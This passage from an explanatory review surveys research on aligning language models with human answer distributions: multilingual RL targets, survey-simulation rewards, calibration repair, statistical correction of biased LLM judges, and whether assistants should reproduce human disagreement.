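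Matching a target can also conflict with getting answers right. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five computer languages. They first taught it to use all five about equally. Training that rewarded only correct solutions then undid this. In programming, for example, the model went back to writing mostly Python. Adding a reward for an even mix, or for a mix of three chosen languages, kept the model close to the target, but its accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than that of the model trained only for correctness. Part of this drop came from the targets, which moved the model away from the languages it was best at.

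In some of these runs, the share of a language that the target required fell below 2%. The reward cannot bring back an answer that the model no longer gives. If a model answers B 0.1% of the time, only about 6% of groups of 64 answers contain a B, and the model learns nothing about B from the other groups. Preserving variety from the start is probably easier than restoring it after other training has removed it.

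### Matching the answers of real people

The targets so far came from the prompt or the researchers. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used Americans' actual answers to 174 survey questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about a respondent's age, religion, party and other details, then predicted that person's answer.

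One reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the respondent's and 0 otherwise. The other compared the model with a group the respondent belonged to, such as Republicans. For questions whose options have no order, this second reward was the share of the group who gave the model's answer minus a running average of how often the model gave that answer for members of the group.

The researchers compared this combination with several alternatives. They measured the distance between distributions by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. They also measured whether the model reproduced the ways in which groups differ from the population as a whole, with 1 for a perfect correlation and 0 for none:

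| | Accuracy, same questions | Divergence | Group differences | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall split for everyone | 46% | 0.007 | 0.00 | 51% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Untrained model | 40% | 0.169 | 0.22 | 51% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Trained directly on the distributions | 47% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 46% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy reward only | 52% | 0.104 | 0.30 | 54% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
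| Both rewards | 52% | 0.068 | 0.33 | 53% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

Adding the distribution reward reduced the divergence by 34.5% on questions from the training data but by only 14.6% on new questions, with almost no change in accuracy. The new questions came from the same panel of Americans, so the study does not show whether the improvement would carry over to another population.

The lowest divergences are misleading because a method can achieve them without capturing how groups differ. Most groups differ only a little from the whole population, so giving every respondent the overall split achieves a divergence of 0.007. The model trained directly on the distributions did almost as well on divergence, but it reproduced group differences worse than the untrained model. Divergence alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to study how Republicans and Democrats differ.

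The two rewards also conflict. Suppose people split 60/40 on a question with unordered options, the model can't tell who chose which, and it answers A with probability s. Answering A earns 0.6 for accuracy on average and 0.6 − s for the distribution, or 1.2 − s in total. Answering B earns 0.4 + 0.4 − (1 − s), or s − 0.2. The two totals are equal when s = 0.7, so this training would lead to a 70/30 split instead of 60/40. If people split 75/25, the model would learn to always answer A.

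Developers could reduce this distortion by giving the distribution reward more weight. With ten times the weight, the model in the 60/40 example would settle at 61/39. It would then match individual respondents less often than if it always answered A, a loss it can't avoid when it knows nothing about them.

### Repairing confidence

Developers can reduce overconfidence without access to the original base model. Applying a single temperature to all outputs is the simplest fix, but it fails when a model is far more overconfident about some questions than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a small network that uses the model's internal state to set a temperature for each token. The network is trained to keep confidence high where the model predicted the next token correctly and to spread the probability evenly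 where it did not.

This leaves accuracy unchanged, as a single temperature does. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.30 to 0.13 on MMLU and from 0.51 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA. These gains carried over to new tasks because the researchers had trained the network on general instructions. But the gains were uneven, and on trivia questions the ECE of a Qwen model fell only from 0.27 to 0.25.

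Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, changed the model itself. They took four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been through RLHF or DPO, and trained them further on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The training used the ordinary next-token loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. It changed only a small set of added parameters and ran on two processors. The researchers tested the models on other questions from the same sources and on a different science exam, and compared the results with those of a single temperature:

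| ECE | Same sources: before | Temperature | Further training | New exam: before | Temperature | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The further training also raised accuracy on the familiar sources by 1 to 4 points, and GPT-4 judged the models' ordinary responses to be about as good as before. Calibration improved on the new exam as well, but it was clearly better than with temperature scaling for only two of the four models. When Xiao and colleagues measured calibration over all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling did better on the familiar sources for every model.

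When the models were also trained to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on the familiar sources rose to 83–85% for three models and 60% for Vicuna, but calibration got worse again. ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10, higher than with the simpler training for all four models, even though the researchers had added a term to the loss that penalises miscalibration. On the new exam, the two kinds of training gave about the same accuracy.

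Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory in which perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. They do not calculate the threshold, which they say depends on the model's architecture. The Llama model had an ECE of 0.02 at 64% accuracy and 0.09 at 83%, so the trade-off appeared somewhere between those two accuracies.

This threshold is probably not a fundamental limit, because a model of any accuracy has an ECE of zero if its stated confidence always equals that accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to come from how the models were trained. The evidence also comes only from multiple-choice questions, so we can infer little from it about confidence in longer answers.

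### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Developers can correct a biased judge without retraining it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) argues for accepting that judges are biased and subtracting the bias from the result. The simplest formula, given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

corrected average = judge's average − judge's average error on items that people labelled

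Suppose a model passes 70% of 1,000 essays. A teacher and the model then both grade another 100 from the same pile, and the teacher passes 60 while the model passes 72. The model's pass rate on these essays is 12 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 58%. On average, this method gives the right answer, however biased the model is.

The human labels still limit the precision of the result. If the model passed 14 of the 100 essays that the teacher failed, and failed two that the teacher passed, the corrected rate has a standard error of 4.1 points. An estimate from the teacher's 100 grades alone would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and the teacher would need to grade 144 essays to bring it down to 4.1. The model's 1,000 grades therefore save the teacher from grading 44 more essays.

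A worse judge would save less. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation in the essay example is 0.45. Arawjo's software also does not allow a correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

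A model judge's scores still need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations, researchers who relied on uncorrected scores were most likely to find false differences between systems when agreement was "almost perfect" by many common measures. This is probably because a very consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

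Subtracting an average error doesn't identify which essays the model graded wrongly. Maia Polo and colleagues adjust individual ratings with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that people's and language models' ratings depend on the same underlying quality, but that features such as length shift the language models' ratings. They fitted it with 20 to 320 human labels. On two benchmarks, the adjusted ratings predicted human ratings better than the raw ones did, on average over six language models. Most of this improvement came from rescaling the language models' ratings, without using any features.

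Compared with people, these model judges underrated long responses. Developers often assume that model judges overrate them, and correcting for that would have moved these judges further from people. The judges also gave less credit for creativity than people did on Chatbot Arena, and different judges tended to share the same biases.

With more human labels, developers can correct many biases at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence separately for different kinds of comparison, such as those where one response is much longer. Across five datasets, this raised the judge's accuracy at predicting people's choices by an average of 4.6 points. But it worked much better with large datasets. The remaining error linked to the order of the responses was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709.

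The tests of Bridge and CaLLM used new items from the same datasets, so they don't show that a correction would work with different raters. The experts and crowdworkers who rated the SummEval news summaries disagreed so much that a correction fitted to one group could make a judge worse for the other. A correction may also need new labels when the prompt changes. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly showed acceptable answers raised a judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. Examples tilted equally far towards rejection had almost no effect.

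### Should an assistant reproduce human disagreement?

A model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their disagreement, since researchers often want to study it. It is less clear that an assistant should reproduce the disagreement among people.

The best argument for varying the advice is that giving millions of people the same advice may turn a 60/40 split between options A and B into near-consensus without anyone having found a better reason for A. Varied advice would avoid this, and individual users would lose little if A and B are about equally good.

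A model that varied its answers to match human disagreement could sometimes give two users with the same problem different advice by chance. Disagreement can also come from ignorance or prejudice. If 40% of people believe a false claim about a vaccine, nobody benefits from an assistant that repeats it 40% of the time. Somebody would also have to decide whose disagreement to reproduce, because Canadians and Pakistanis may split very differently on the same question.

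An assistant can avoid much of this dilemma by describing the alternatives in a single response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do something similar for medical diagnosis. They rewarded the model for each correct diagnosis in a list of three, rather than for a single answer. In one version, they also penalised it for the squared error of its stated confidence in each diagnosis.

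When the lists did not include confidence, 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, compared with 62% when a model trained to give one answer responded three times. The lists also used 43% fewer tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the standard model. The new training does not seem to be the cause of this lower accuracy, because the standard model's first diagnosis was also right 42% of the time when the researchers asked it for a list.

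A list is therefore worse for someone who will act on the first answer, but better for a doctor deciding which tests to order. The study compared the lists with accepted diagnoses, so it does not show that a model's percentages would match the share of doctors who favour each diagnosis. When a factual question has one well-established answer, a list would add little.

When people disagree because their circumstances or values differ, an assistant can also ask each user about theirs. If it learned enough to recommend what suits each user, it might recommend A to about 60 people in 100 and B to the rest, without choosing at random. Demographic details are a poor substitute for asking. In the survey experiment, the model was given up to 12 facts about each person and still predicted only about half of their answers.

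Random variation seems reasonable when naming a cat or opening a story. For advice with serious consequences, it is better to explain the disagreement and ask about the user's situation than to choose at random.

### Which gaps are structural?

The known gaps fall into four groups, because some are not structural in any of the three senses:

| Gap | Is it structural? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
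| Answers vary less than people's | It follows from the objective | Rewards that depend on how often the model gives each answer |
| Overconfidence after further training | It follows from the objective | Temperatures, or training that penalises confident mistakes |
| Responses that people approve of and later regret | It follows from the objective | Ratings collected after people have seen the consequences |
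| Excess randomness in long prose | It persists at any affordable scale | Better training data, or a practical version of the method that Cao and colleagues proved possible |
| Distance from people's average moral choices | It probably persists at any affordable scale | Training on people's choices |
| Judges that misread a scale or lack the raters' criteria | No | Full guidelines, or a correction from human labels |
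| Poor predictions for populations that are rare in web text | Probably not | More data from those populations |
| One answer for everyone when people disagree | It is impossible to remove | Describing the disagreement, or learning about the user |
| Correct answers where most people are wrong | It is impossible to remove | Predicting people's answers as a separate task |

The entries about affordable scale are the least certain because they assume that developers will keep using the same methods, and newer model families already lose excess randomness faster with size than older ones do. By contrast, the two impossible cases would also be impossible for a person. A doctor who gives every patient the same advice can't agree with all of them, and a doctor who knows that a common belief about vaccines is false can't give an answer that is both correct and shared by most people.
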